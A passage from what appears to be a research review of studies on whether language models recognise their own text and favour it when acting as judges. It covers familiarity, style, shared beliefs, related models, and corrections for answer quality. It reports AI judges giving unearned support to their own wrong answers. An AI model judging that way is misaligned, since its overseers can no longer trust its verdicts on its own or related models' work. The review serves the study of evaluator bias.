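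*Self-Generated Text Recognition* describes a better test, in which researchers trained GPT-OSS 20B to identify text by another model, Qwen 3.0 30B, as its own. When GPT-OSS then ranked several models' answers to the same instructions, it placed Qwen's answers 1.14 ranks higher on average than before the training. Ranking many answers differs from picking one of two, so a shared rule for choosing is a less likely explanation, though still possible. The effect was strongest when the training most resembled the judging task. But Llama 3.1 8B usually ranked its own text lower after learning to recognise it.

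Both studies changed the models through training. They show that a model can learn to favour text it claims as its own, but not that recognition causes self-preference in an ordinary model. An ordinary model may instead favour its own text because the wording is familiar.

### Picking the best answer instead of one's own

A model can also pass the pairwise task by choosing the better text, if its own is usually better. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, found this pattern in ten models. They based their test on security questions, such as "What was the name of your first teacher?" Each model wrote questions meant to help it recognise its own answers. All ten models answered them, and each then tried to identify which answers were its own.

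Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time, well below chance. In general, models picked the stronger model's answer, whether or not it was their own. The pattern was much the same when models were asked which answer they preferred.

Some successes depended on obvious clues. Llama 3 70B often opened with a compliment or excitement, and Opus with a mild refusal. Opus identified its own answers 82% of the time when they had such an opening, but still 62% of the time when they had neither an opening nor a refusal. The quality of its answers could explain the remaining advantage, since Opus was among the strongest models in the test.

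*Self-Generated Text Recognition* tries to separate recognition from quality in 21 models. It uses ratings from the Arena leaderboard, where people vote on which model's answer is better, to estimate how well each judge would do against a model with the same rating. By this estimate, 21 of 23 judge configurations would score above chance in the pairwise task, 17 of them by a statistically clear margin. In the yes/no task, 19 of 23 would, all by a statistically clear margin. Quality therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the results. However, models with the same overall rating may not answer a particular question equally well, and the researchers did not control for length.

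These figures are for texts in the user's turn, which is also where re-asking in a fresh context puts the claim. When a single text was in the model's own turn, recognition at equal ratings was within five points of chance. Moving a claim to the user's turn may therefore remove self-attribution bias but make the text's style easier to recognise.

### What a "no" can hide

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, reached a more negative result. Ten models each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then judged all the texts. When asked to name the model that wrote each text, they were right between 10% and 11% of the time, no better than guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. Only four of the ten models ever named themselves.

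In the yes/no task, average accuracy was 82.1% for the shorter texts and 72.3% for the longer ones. Bai and colleagues conclude that the models failed, because a model would score 90% by always answering "no" when nine texts in ten are by others. That comparison is too harsh. A model that answered "yes" for 80% of its own texts and 20% of the others would clearly recognise its own writing, but its accuracy would be only 80%.

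Their F1 scores are more informative. This imaginary model would have an F1 of 44%, whereas every model in the study scored below 30%. Strong recognition is therefore unlikely, at least in the models that sometimes answered "yes". The scores are weak evidence about the models that almost never did, including GPT-5. In one reasoning trace, GPT-5 leaned towards "no", reasoning that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain.

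A model that nearly always answers "no" when asked whether it wrote a text might still distinguish its own texts from others'. For example, it might give "yes" a probability of 4% for its own texts and 1% for others. An AUROC calculated from those probabilities would show the difference, but balanced accuracy calculated from the answers would not.

Self-recognition needs checking model by model, as GPT-4's results show. In the yes/no task, Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave a higher average probability to having written summaries by Llama 2, a weaker model (19.5%), than to having written its own (3.9%). The figures were 3.0% for GPT-3.5's summaries and 1.3% for human ones. Without the Llama 2 result, these low figures would look like weak recognition combined with a general tendency to answer "no".

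A pairwise task also avoids the reluctance to answer "yes". In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) gave GPT-5 and four other models both the yes/no task and the pairwise task, using short programs. GPT-5 did not answer "yes" for any of 1,668 programs, but when shown one of its own programs alongside one by Grok 4 Fast, it picked its own 81.9% of the time.

GPT-5 could tell its own programs from Grok's, but probably not because it knew its own style. Its programs almost always contained a docstring, a short description of what the code does, and Grok's usually didn't. Picking the program with a docstring would have scored 91.8%. When the researchers removed docstrings and comments and standardised names and formatting, GPT-5's score fell to 45.2%. A simple statistical classifier trained on labelled examples still identified the author in 93.9% of those pairs, so the code contained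 clues that GPT-5 didn't use.

Across 14 combinations of judge and opponent, accuracy correlated strongly (0.93) with how often the judge's own program was the longer one. DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the shortest programs of the four models compared most fully, scored about 30% against every opponent. In the yes/no task, where judges saw one program at a time, balanced accuracy for the five models was between 49% and 58%.

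Scores far below chance can also show that a model can tell texts apart. Barkhordar and Thapa told GPT-5.3-Codex that one of two programs was by Claude Opus 4.6 and the other by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and asked which was Claude's. It was right only 7.8% of the time. A judge that couldn't distinguish the programs would have scored about 50%, so GPT-5.3-Codex must have told them apart but swapped the names. One possible reason is that a smaller Claude model documents nearly all its code, while Opus 4.6 rarely did so in this test.

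### Signals inside the model

A model's answers depend on how readily it claims a text as its own, so some researchers look at its activations instead. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, first tested the model's answers. The model could distinguish its own text from human text, but it could hardly distinguish its own from other chat models' text once all the texts had the same length. In the yes/no task, it gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the human text in 52% to 66% of cases, depending on the collection of texts. The base model, which had no post-training, performed at chance.

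The researchers then averaged the difference in activations between the model's own texts and human ones, using pairs that the model had judged correctly. Adding this difference to the activations at the right strength made the model claim to have written almost any text, and subtracting it made the model deny having written any. When they removed this component from the activations, the model claimed under 30% of texts instead of about 50%. The intervention had little effect on an unrelated yes/no task, so it didn't simply make the model more agreeable.

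This is good evidence that the component influences claims of authorship, but weaker evidence that it detects authorship. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, while those at the other extreme were unpleasant or technical. The component may therefore respond to how much a text sounds like a chat assistant, which would be little help in recognising whether the model wrote a plain sentence giving a date.

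In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that models hold more information about authorship than their answers show. Three models of about 8 billion parameters had average accuracies between 39% and 49% in the yes/no task. The researchers then used labelled examples to find activation patterns that separated each model's own texts from others, and altered the activations so that the answer followed those patterns. This raised average accuracy to between 66% and 88%.

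Zhou and colleagues suggest that the information is lost when the model turns its activations into words. But their method supplies the verdict, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the model had reached that verdict on its own. Barkhordar and Thapa's code classifier separated authors by differences in the texts alone, without using any model's internals. Activations reflect the text a model reads, so they would probably differ too, whether or not the model uses the difference. The same caution applies to *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), which reports that activations separate a model's summaries from human ones even when they are very short.

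*From Simulation to Enaction* looks for an effect on the model's behaviour, measured by entropy, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few possible next words. Llama 3.1 70B read its own answers and those of four other models to the same 20 prompts. Its predictions had the lowest entropy on its own answers, even when they appeared in the user's turn. All five models showed this pattern when the text was in the assistant's turn. The base version of Llama did not, and the effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters.

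A model may therefore process its own text differently even in a fresh context. But lower entropy doesn't mean that the model has identified the author, and the study doesn't test whether lower entropy makes a judge more lenient.

Models can also use information that exists only in the original conversation. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models which word came to mind when they read a sentence, but inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. When asked whether it had meant to say that word, Claude usually called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, adding a pattern that represents bread to the model's activations before the inserted answer. With this change, Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intended. Adding the pattern after the answer did not have this effect.

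This suggests that the model compares the word in its turn with what its earlier activations had prepared it to say. *From Simulation to Enaction* finds a similar comparison in Llama 3.1 70B when the model reports whether someone else wrote the start of its answer. That comparison doesn't depend on the activations linked to entropy, so a model could process its own text differently from other text even if it fails to report that the text is its own.

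When a new conversation contains only the claim, the model has nothing to compare it with. Adding the original question might restore some of the comparison, because the model could then prepare an answer before reading the claim. This is another reason to make each claim stand alone.

### How recognisable a single sentence is

Some models can recognise their own text from a single sentence. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B whether it had written each of 40 one-sentence news summaries, half of them its own and half written by people. The average probability it gave of being the author was 0.85 for its own summaries and 0.16 for the human ones.

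However, it was about as likely to claim authorship of summaries by its base model, which had not been written in the assistant role. It also claimed summaries it had written while playing a librarian (0.89), but not those it had written as a pirate (0.05). The model seems to judge whether its usual assistant persona could have written a summary, rather than who actually wrote it.

A model should find it harder to recognise its own claim, such as "The Suez Canal opened in 1859", than its own news summary. Summarising an article involves choosing what to mention and how to connect it, whereas stating a date leaves few choices. Many models would write exactly the same sentence, so the text could not identify its author. Similarly, when Barkhordar and Thapa removed the stylistic features from short programs, between 26% and 33% of the programs became identical for three pairs of models.

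Length predicts recognition less reliably. GPT-4 recognised its three- or four-line summaries somewhat better than its one-sentence ones (scores of 0.75 and 0.67), but GPT-3.5 did slightly worse on the longer ones. An unusual detail could matter more than length. If a model invents a book title to support its date, the title may be easier to recognise than a paragraph of ordinary facts.

To measure recognition in a particular study, a researcher can mix the model's claims with an equal number by other models and tell the model that half are its own. They then ask the model whether it wrote each claim, using a separate fresh context each time. From the probabilities of "yes", they can compute an AUROC and compare it with that of a simple rule, such as "the longer claims are mine". An AUROC near 0.5 means the model shows no sign of recognising its claims when asked, but doesn't rule out the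 kind of effect that entropy reveals. To check for that effect, the researcher can have another model reword all the claims in one plain style and see whether the endorsement rates change.

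## Why a model may prefer its own unlabelled text

A model acting as a judge can favour its own text without recognising it, because of features that text usually has, such as familiar wording or opinions it also expresses when judging. Some of these features would lead the model to endorse other models' errors just as readily, so they affect how a researcher should interpret a verdict from a fresh context.

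### Familiar text

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. If the model gives the text's N tokens the probabilities p₁ to p_N as it reads,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model is given "The Suez Canal" and assigns the next three tokens, "opened in 1859", probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, so the perplexity of these tokens is 4, as if each were one of four equally likely options. If the text had "debuted" instead of "opened", with a probability of 1/32, the perplexity would double to 8, even though the claim is the same.

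A model tends to write tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text is usually predictable to it. If it gives predictable text higher marks when acting as a judge, it will therefore favour its own text, even without identifying the author.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether models favour text that is more predictable to them. Six open models judged pairs of answers that people had voted on in Chatbot Arena. The researchers grouped the pairs by the difference in the answers' perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the judge. Four of the six judges favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than the human voters did. This comparison matters because predictable text might also be better. For these four judges, the pattern was much the same whether or not one of the answers was their own. All six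 judges also assigned lower perplexity, on average, to their own answers than to other models' answers.

This is good evidence that some judges favour familiar text, but it doesn't explain all self-preference. Wataoka and colleagues also measured how often each judge agreed with voters who preferred the judge's own answer, and subtracted how often it agreed with voters who preferred the rival's. GPT-4 had the largest gap of the eight judges, 0.52 (94.5% against 42.5%), but the researchers couldn't obtain its perplexities, so they couldn't test whether it favoured familiar text. One of the four judges that favoured predictable text, oasst-pythia-12b, slightly undervalued its own answers. GPT-4's gap may overstate its self-preference, because voters preferred the rival's answer in only 278 of 2,238 cases, and GPT-4 may have been right to disagree with some of those votes.

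One of their examples suggests that style matters too. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings before giving a list, while GPT-3.5 just gave one. The voter preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own.

### Style

Small changes in wording can make a judge less likely to favour its own answer. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) had models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and give a short reason for each answer. Each model then judged its own answer against another model's. Mahbub and Feng focused on pairs in which the judge's answer was wrong and the other was right, and had a separate model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms.

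The judges then chose the right answer more often. Among four judges added to check the result, accuracy rose by 3 to 7 percentage points, with Mistral Small improving from 26.8% to 33.5%. The synonyms don't seem to have made the answers worse. Human raters found no difference in quality across 500 examples, and the same changes affected judges much less when they compared two other models' answers.

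Mahbub and Feng conclude that the synonyms worked by making the text harder for the judge to recognise. But self-recognition in those four judges fell by only 1 to 3 points, which may not account for the whole improvement. Reduced familiarity could produce the same result, because an unexpected synonym makes a text less predictable. Some methods for detecting machine-written text rely on predictability falling more when a model's own text is changed, which would also explain why the judges reacted less to changes in other models' answers.

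The synonyms could also make a judge reject its own correct answers. When Mahbub and Feng included pairs in which the judge had been right, overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell for three, including a drop of 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

In a further experiment, the judge paraphrased the other model's answer so that both answers were in its own style. Self-preference and self-recognition both increased, although the researchers had expected self-preference to fall further. They attribute the increase to the judge choosing the answer it agrees with once the styles match. The judge may also have weakened arguments it disagreed with while paraphrasing them, which the human raters could not have caught because they checked only the synonym changes.

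A further experiment tested whether a judge's preference followed writing style or its earlier opinion. It paired the judge's original wrong option with the other model's reasoning, and the right option with reasoning the judge had written for it. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the right option, even though they had originally rejected it, while the two weaker judges became more likely to choose their original wrong option. The stronger judges' results suggest that familiar writing can outweigh an earlier opinion, although these models may also have written better arguments.

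The result is different when a third model rewrites both answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite pairs of answers to open-ended requests in a single style, either "attractive" or "humorous". They measured self-preference as the share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer, minus the share in which a panel of other models chose it:

| Judge | New style | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
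|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | Attractive | 18.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base model | Attractive | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Humorous | 8.4% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Humorous | 2.0% | 1.2% |

Guessing may also partly explain the falls for the smaller models. A judge that guesses chooses its own answer half the time, so it seems biased if its answer is better less than half the time. If rewriting brings the two answers closer in quality, this apparent bias shrinks even though the judge is still guessing.

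The type of question may explain why self-preference fell here but rose when Mahbub and Feng's judges did the paraphrasing. Two answers to an open-ended request can both be good without contradicting each other. Mahbub and Feng's pairs always contained one right and one wrong answer, so the judge could still go by its own opinion of which was right after the differences in style were gone.

### Shared beliefs and reasoning

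A model may check an answer by, in effect, answering the question again and comparing the results. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, discussing the work of Panickssery and colleagues, points out that two runs of the same model will agree more often than runs of two different models. A model will therefore tend to mark its own answers correct, much as a person would if they answered the same question twice.

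A model may accept its own false claim because it repeats the error that produced it. This can look like self-preference, but it doesn't depend on who wrote the claim. A model that has wrongly learned that the Suez Canal opened in 1859 would accept that date from any source. If it repeats its earlier faulty reasoning, it would also accept another model's answer based on that reasoning.

A model's beliefs can influence its verdict even when it isn't asked to judge whether something is true. The UIUC Conversational AI Lab's *prior prejudice* describes tests in which 15 models rated the persuasiveness of texts on a seven-point scale. Models gave one-sentence claims they agreed with higher scores than opposing claims of the same form, and the largest gap was 3.4 points. These claims are about as short as the Suez sentence and have little style for a model to prefer.

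Training on the same data can make two models more alike in style and beliefs. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same collection of conversations and had each model judge both models' answers. Self-preference was 2.1% for the trained Llama and 1.1% for the trained Qwen, compared with 6.1% and 7.6% for the developers' chat versions. If shared training makes a judge favour itself less over another model, it may also lead the judge to favour related models.

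### Related models

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether judges favour models trained on the judges' own answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, and the three large models then judged the trained copies against one another.

For each pair of students, the researchers compared the win rate each student received from its own teacher with the average of its win rates from both teachers. If a student gets 60% from its own teacher and 40% from the other, the average is 50% and the excess is 10 points, or 20% of the average. The score is the mean of the two students' relative excesses. Because both teachers judge the same answers, a student's quality alone can't produce a high score.

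Students of GPT-4o and Gemini, based on Mistral 7B, gave the following results with different judges:

| Who wrote the student's training answers | Score |
|---|---|
| The judge | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% with the same prompts, 22.3% with new ones |
| A close relative of the judge, such as GPT-4o when GPT-4 Turbo judges | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative, such as GPT-4o when GPT-3.5 Turbo judges | 2.8% |

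The preference weakened as the relationship became more distant, but the oldest judges were also less capable, and a judge that often guesses can't show much preference. The preference also depended on the pair of models. When GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 judged each other's students, the scores were close to zero (−0.1% and 1.7%). The large scores all came from pairs that included Gemini, perhaps because GPT-4o and Llama favour similar answers.

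The judges couldn't reliably identify their students' text. Their accuracy was between 30% and 53%, where guessing would get about 50%. A small classifier trained on examples was 82.4% accurate at identifying which of the three teachers a student had learned from, so the teachers had left traces in the students' writing. When Li and colleagues had another model remove stylistic features from the answers, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The preference was weakest for questions with a definite answer, such as maths problems.

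In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi model families compared answers from all four families, but no judge rated its own answers. Qwen's answers were the best overall and Yi's the worst, so differences in quality could distort the apparent bias. Qwen judges seemed strongly biased, giving Qwen answers 16 points more support than other answers, while Yi judges seemed unbiased.

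The researchers removed this effect by comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers. Yi's answers received 49.7% support from Yi judges and an average of 42.1% from the others, a lift of 7.6 points. The lifts were 8.4 points for Gemma, 7.6 for Qwen and 3.4 for Llama. In more than half of the pairs, the winner changed when the answers swapped places. The researchers counted those pairs as ties, so the lifts might have been larger with more consistent judges.

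Familiarity could account for much of this preference. Answers from the judge's own family had an average log-probability of −0.69 per token, against −1.38 for other families (perplexities of about 2 and 4). When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the estimated effect of belonging to the same family fell by 61%. They warn against reading this as the share caused by familiarity, because something else could make related text both more predictable and more appealing. A better test would change the predictability of answers while keeping their quality the same.

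Two versions of a model can have different standards, which matters if a researcher uses one to check the other's claims. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, November 2026) reports a small experiment with models trained to have different characters. The judge's character affected the scores it gave to identical stories, but judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family. Judges were also no better at recognising the author's character when the author came from their own family.

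### A taste for model-written text

The preference may also extend to text by language models in general. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) had models choose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. The models usually chose the model-written description. For products, all five models tested chose GPT-4's description over the human one 77% to 95% of the time, whereas people chose it 36% of the time.

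The same five models wrote the descriptions and made the choices, so the results can also show whether each model gave its own text an extra advantage. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 choices with the model

share choosing the model's text = baseline + writer's appeal + chooser's general leaning + premium × own

The variable "own" is 1 for the chooser's own text and 0 otherwise, as in the model Chae and colleagues fitted to story selections. The premium is the chooser's remaining preference for its own text after accounting for how much the writer appeals to all choosers and how readily the chooser picks model-written text from any source.

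The overall premium was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. It was 1.3 points for products, −1.0 for papers and 5.4 for films, none of them statistically significant. The analysis had a 97% chance of detecting an overall premium of 5 points but could easily have missed one below 3. A large premium is therefore unlikely in this experiment, but a small one is possible.

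Żatuchin heads Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a commercial interest. The question matters to that business because a single text can appeal to all models if they share one taste. The underlying counts are public, so other researchers can check the calculation.

A more important limit of the design is that the models always chose between a human text and a model's text, never between texts by two models. A judge could prefer both its own text and another model's to the human version, yet still favour its own when comparing the two directly. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

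Żatuchin contrasts this result with a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which models answered questions using one retrieved passage and one model-written passage. The estimated extra preference for a model's own passage was 14.8 points, though this figure is very uncertain because it comes from only four models. A passage that a model writes to answer a question probably contains the answer the model would give anyway, so the preference may reflect agreement between the passage and that answer. Descriptions of the same product leave much less room for such agreement or disagreement.

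### Predictions for a short factual claim

These causes lead to different predictions for a model that has given 1859 as the canal's opening date and now sees the claim in a fresh context:

| Cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Familiar text | The model endorses the claim less often in unusual wording, even if another model wrote it |
| Style | The model endorses the claim less often after rewording, if the original wording was typical of its own writing |
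| Shared beliefs | The model endorses 1859 in any wording and from any author |
| Related models | The model also endorses false claims by its relatives more often than equally plausible ones by unrelated models |
| Taste for model-written text | The model endorses false claims by any language model more often than similar ones by people |

Style should matter little in a sentence this plain, but familiarity is harder to rule out. In the example above, the probability of 1/8 for "1859" partly reflects the model's belief about the date, so the claim's perplexity depends on the model's beliefs as well as the wording. Replacing "opened" with "debuted" while keeping the date would test the effect of the wording. If the endorsement rate stays the same, a shared belief is the more likely explanation, and the model may be unable to detect the error.

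The choice of comparison claims also matters. If a researcher compares the model's false claims with people's false claims, a general preference for model-written text could look like self-preference. If the other claims come from a closely related model, the comparison could miss a preference for the whole model family. Matched answers from an unrelated model reduce both problems. If that model also gave 1859 and the judge endorses both versions equally often, the judge isn't favouring its own.

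## How much self-preference remains after controlling for quality and difficulty

Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model from Alibaba, judged its own solutions to a set of maths problems against those of Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, and preferred its own 86% of the time. When it judged the same solutions against GPT-4o's, it preferred its own only 16% of the time. Self-preference can't explain that difference, because Qwen's solutions were the same in both comparisons. Qwen was right far more often than Mistral, so a raw figure such as 86% is poor evidence of self-preference.

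Raw self-preference figures also mislead when the judge got the question wrong. A judge that wrongly dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1859 will choose that answer whoever wrote it, which looks like favouritism if the answer is its own.

### Warranted and unwarranted choices

The Qwen figures come from *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which uses questions with checkable answers. Eleven models judged their own answers against those of seven other models on 500 maths problems, 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions from MMLU and a set of programming tasks. The judges were not told which model wrote each answer and could declare a tie. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and opposite verdicts counted as a tie.

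To separate good judgment from bias, Chen and colleagues looked at pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. If the judge chose its own answer, the choice was warranted when that answer was right and unwarranted when it was wrong. This gives two measures:

warranted share = warranted choices ÷ all choices of the judge's own answer

unwarranted rate = unwarranted choices ÷ all pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong

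The table gives averages over the seven opponents, in the order maths, knowledge, code:

| Judge | Warranted share | Unwarranted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52%, 33%, 53% | 33%, 30%, 44% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 81%, 69%, 87% | 64%, 47%, 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97%, 89%, 81% | 34%, 73%, 44% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97%, 84%, 85% | 86%, 74%, 63% |

When the strongest models chose their own answers, they were usually right to do so. But the share of these choices that are warranted can be high even for a judge that always chooses its own answer, if its opponents are weak. Against Mistral 7B on maths, 99.1% of Qwen2.5-72B's choices of its own answer were warranted, yet it also chose its own answer in every pair where that answer was wrong. Those pairs hardly affected the share because Qwen was rarely wrong where Mistral was right. Against GPT-4o on the knowledge questions, only 45.0% of Qwen's choices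 of its own answer were warranted.

The unwarranted rate is more informative, and it tends to be higher for stronger models. Chen and colleagues conclude that capable models make fewer errors but more strongly favour the errors they do make. The maths figures are weak evidence for this. Qwen2.5-72B's 86% is an unweighted average over seven opponents. Its rate was 100% against five of them, probably from a handful of cases each, but 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral Small. However, the rate also tends to be higher for stronger models on the knowledge questions, where it ranges from 30% for Llama 3.2 3B to 76% for Qwen2.5-32B.

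Judges made fewer unwarranted choices when they reasoned before giving a verdict. When Qwen2.5-32B wrote a short explanation first, its rate of such choices fell from 76.0% to 57.1% on knowledge questions and from 50.2% to 30.1% on code. A reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-32B had a rate of 5.4% on code, but it also wrote its own answers, so it was judging different mistakes from Qwen2.5-32B.

These falls may reflect greater accuracy rather than less favouritism. A judge that works through a problem again may find the right answer, and would then reject the wrong one whoever wrote it. Chen and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations because the wrong answer in every comparison is the judge's own.

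### Matched answers as a baseline

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reran four earlier studies of self-preference, including the one by Chen and colleagues. They added the missing comparison by having each judge also assess other models' wrong answers to the questions the judge itself had got wrong.

They record a vote as a probability. Let s(A, B) be the probability that the judge votes for A over B, averaged over both orders. If the judge's own answer is the better one in a share q of all pairs, its total bias is

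average of s(own, other) − q = (1 − q) × U − q × (1 − W)

U is the judge's average vote for its own answer when that answer is worse, and W is the average when it is better. Suppose the judge's answer is better in 80% of comparisons (q), W is 90% and U is 60%. The judge then votes for itself 84% of the time, only 4 points more than it should, because its votes against its better answers largely offset its votes for its worse ones. But when its answer is worse, it still votes for itself 60% of the time. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on U, the unearned preference.

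Some of that preference would go to any wrong answer. To measure how much, they take a matched answer, meaning another model's answer that also loses to the same reference answer, and calculate

excess = average of [s(own answer, reference) − s(matched answer, reference)]

Suppose a judge has said that the Suez Canal opened in 1859, and the reference answer is 1869. Two other models were also wrong. The judge compares each wrong answer with the reference twice, in both orders:

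| Wrong answer | Vote when shown first | Vote when shown second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own, 1859 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Model A's, 1859 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Model B's, 1863 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

The unearned preference is 60% and the two matched answers average 54%, so the excess is 6 points. Repeating this calculation for every question the judge got wrong gives an average excess, and a paired t-test shows whether that average is larger than chance would produce.

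The correction had very different effects on different judges. The matched figures in this table follow from the other two columns:

| Judge and test | Own wrong answer | Matched wrong answer | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading comprehension (QuALITY) | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | 39.1% | 32.3% | +6.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
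| Llama 3.3 70B, knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths (MATH500) | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Qwen2.5-7B showed no sign of favouring itself. It gave its own wrong answers 30% of the vote, which could look like self-preference without the baseline, but it gave other models' wrong answers even more. Gemma 2 9B did favour itself, giving its own inferior answers more than twice the support it gave matched answers from other models.

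The GPT-4 result is harder to interpret. GPT-4's summaries were matched with summaries from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-5 had compared each summary with the reference and judged both sets worse. The newer models' summaries may still have been better than GPT-4's, in which case GPT-4 was right to give them more support.

### What the 89.6% and the 51% count

In the main text, Roytburg and colleagues report that the correction removes 89.6% of self-preference, and their table of results supports this. The figure is the average relative fall across 50 of the 54 combinations of judge and test, leaving out the four with news summaries. The abstract is confusing because it can be read as saying that the results that survive the correction account for 89.6% of all self-preference.

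The abstract also describes the 51% as a share of examples, but it matches the share of combinations whose excess is still statistically significant (28 of 54).

The remaining 10.4% isn't typical of any judge, because judges that disfavour their own answers offset those that favour them. Their negative excess counts as a fall of more than 100% (121.7% for Qwen2.5-7B on reading comprehension). In the 28 combinations where the excess is significant, about a quarter of the unearned preference remains on average, or roughly 10 points, with a range from 1 to 23.

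### What matching can miss

A matched answer can be wrong in a different way from the judge's own, as with 1863 in the example. The judge may then prefer 1859 because it rates that date as correct, whoever wrote it. Leaving out model B reduces the excess in the example from 6 points to 3.

Roytburg and colleagues tested whether shared mistakes explain the self-preference by using only matched answers with the same wrong result, on maths, knowledge and code. Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B still favoured their own versions, by 13.5, 11.8 and 7.9 points. The other eight judges showed no excess. Shared mistakes therefore don't fully explain the self-preference of the three large judges, which perhaps respond to the style or familiarity of their own explanations. The exact numbers are uncertain because the appendix that reports this test doesn't fully agree with the main results. For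 all matched answers, the appendix gives Gemma 2 27B an excess of −6.8 points, whereas the main results for the same three tests average +3.6.

A judge may also favour answers from its own model family, so using them as matched answers could hide a bias in the other direction. Leaving them out made little difference.

Correcting for the baseline also changes the apparent effect of reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues had five judges reason before voting. On the knowledge questions, self-preference in excess of the baseline fell for all five. The paper describes these results as a rise, which fits the uncorrected preference for four of the judges. On code the excess fell for four of the five, but on maths it rose for three, including Qwen2.5-14B, which went from −2.8 to +18.4 points. The two rounds covered different numbers of questions, so they are only roughly comparable. Reasoning probably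 improves judges' accuracy more consistently than it reduces their favouritism.

### Open-ended answers

Many requests have no single right answer, and researchers then need another measure of quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then scored all 5,364 answers, and three trained people rated each answer on the same qualities, such as completeness and factual accuracy. The researchers fitted the model

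judge's score = judge's baseline + b × human score + S × own + F × same family

with a further adjustment for the quality being rated. "Own" and "same family" are 1 when they apply and 0 otherwise. S is therefore the bonus a judge gives itself over an unrelated model whose answer people rated equally good.

The bonus was positive for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for two older Claude models, and negative for Llama 3 8B. It was only around 0.02, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.00, so a bonus of that size can still change a ranking.

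For the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, S was larger for correctness, which includes factual accuracy, than for most other qualities. Correctness is the quality that matters for the Suez claim, but it is also the one for which a judge's inability to see errors is most likely to look like self-preference. Human scores adjust for how good the answer is, but not for whether the judge could have noticed the mistake. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that noise in the human ratings could also inflate S, but replacing those ratings with scores from unrelated models gave similar results.

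Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead looked for pairs of equally good answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 models' answers to 100 prompts from 0 to 10, and answers within 0.25 points of each other counted as equal. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones by others. A choice counted only if the judge made it in both orders. The bias is

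bias = share of equal pairs in which the judge chooses its own answer − share in which it chooses a given answer when neither is its own

| Judge | Chooses its own answer | Baseline without its own answers | Bias in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 |
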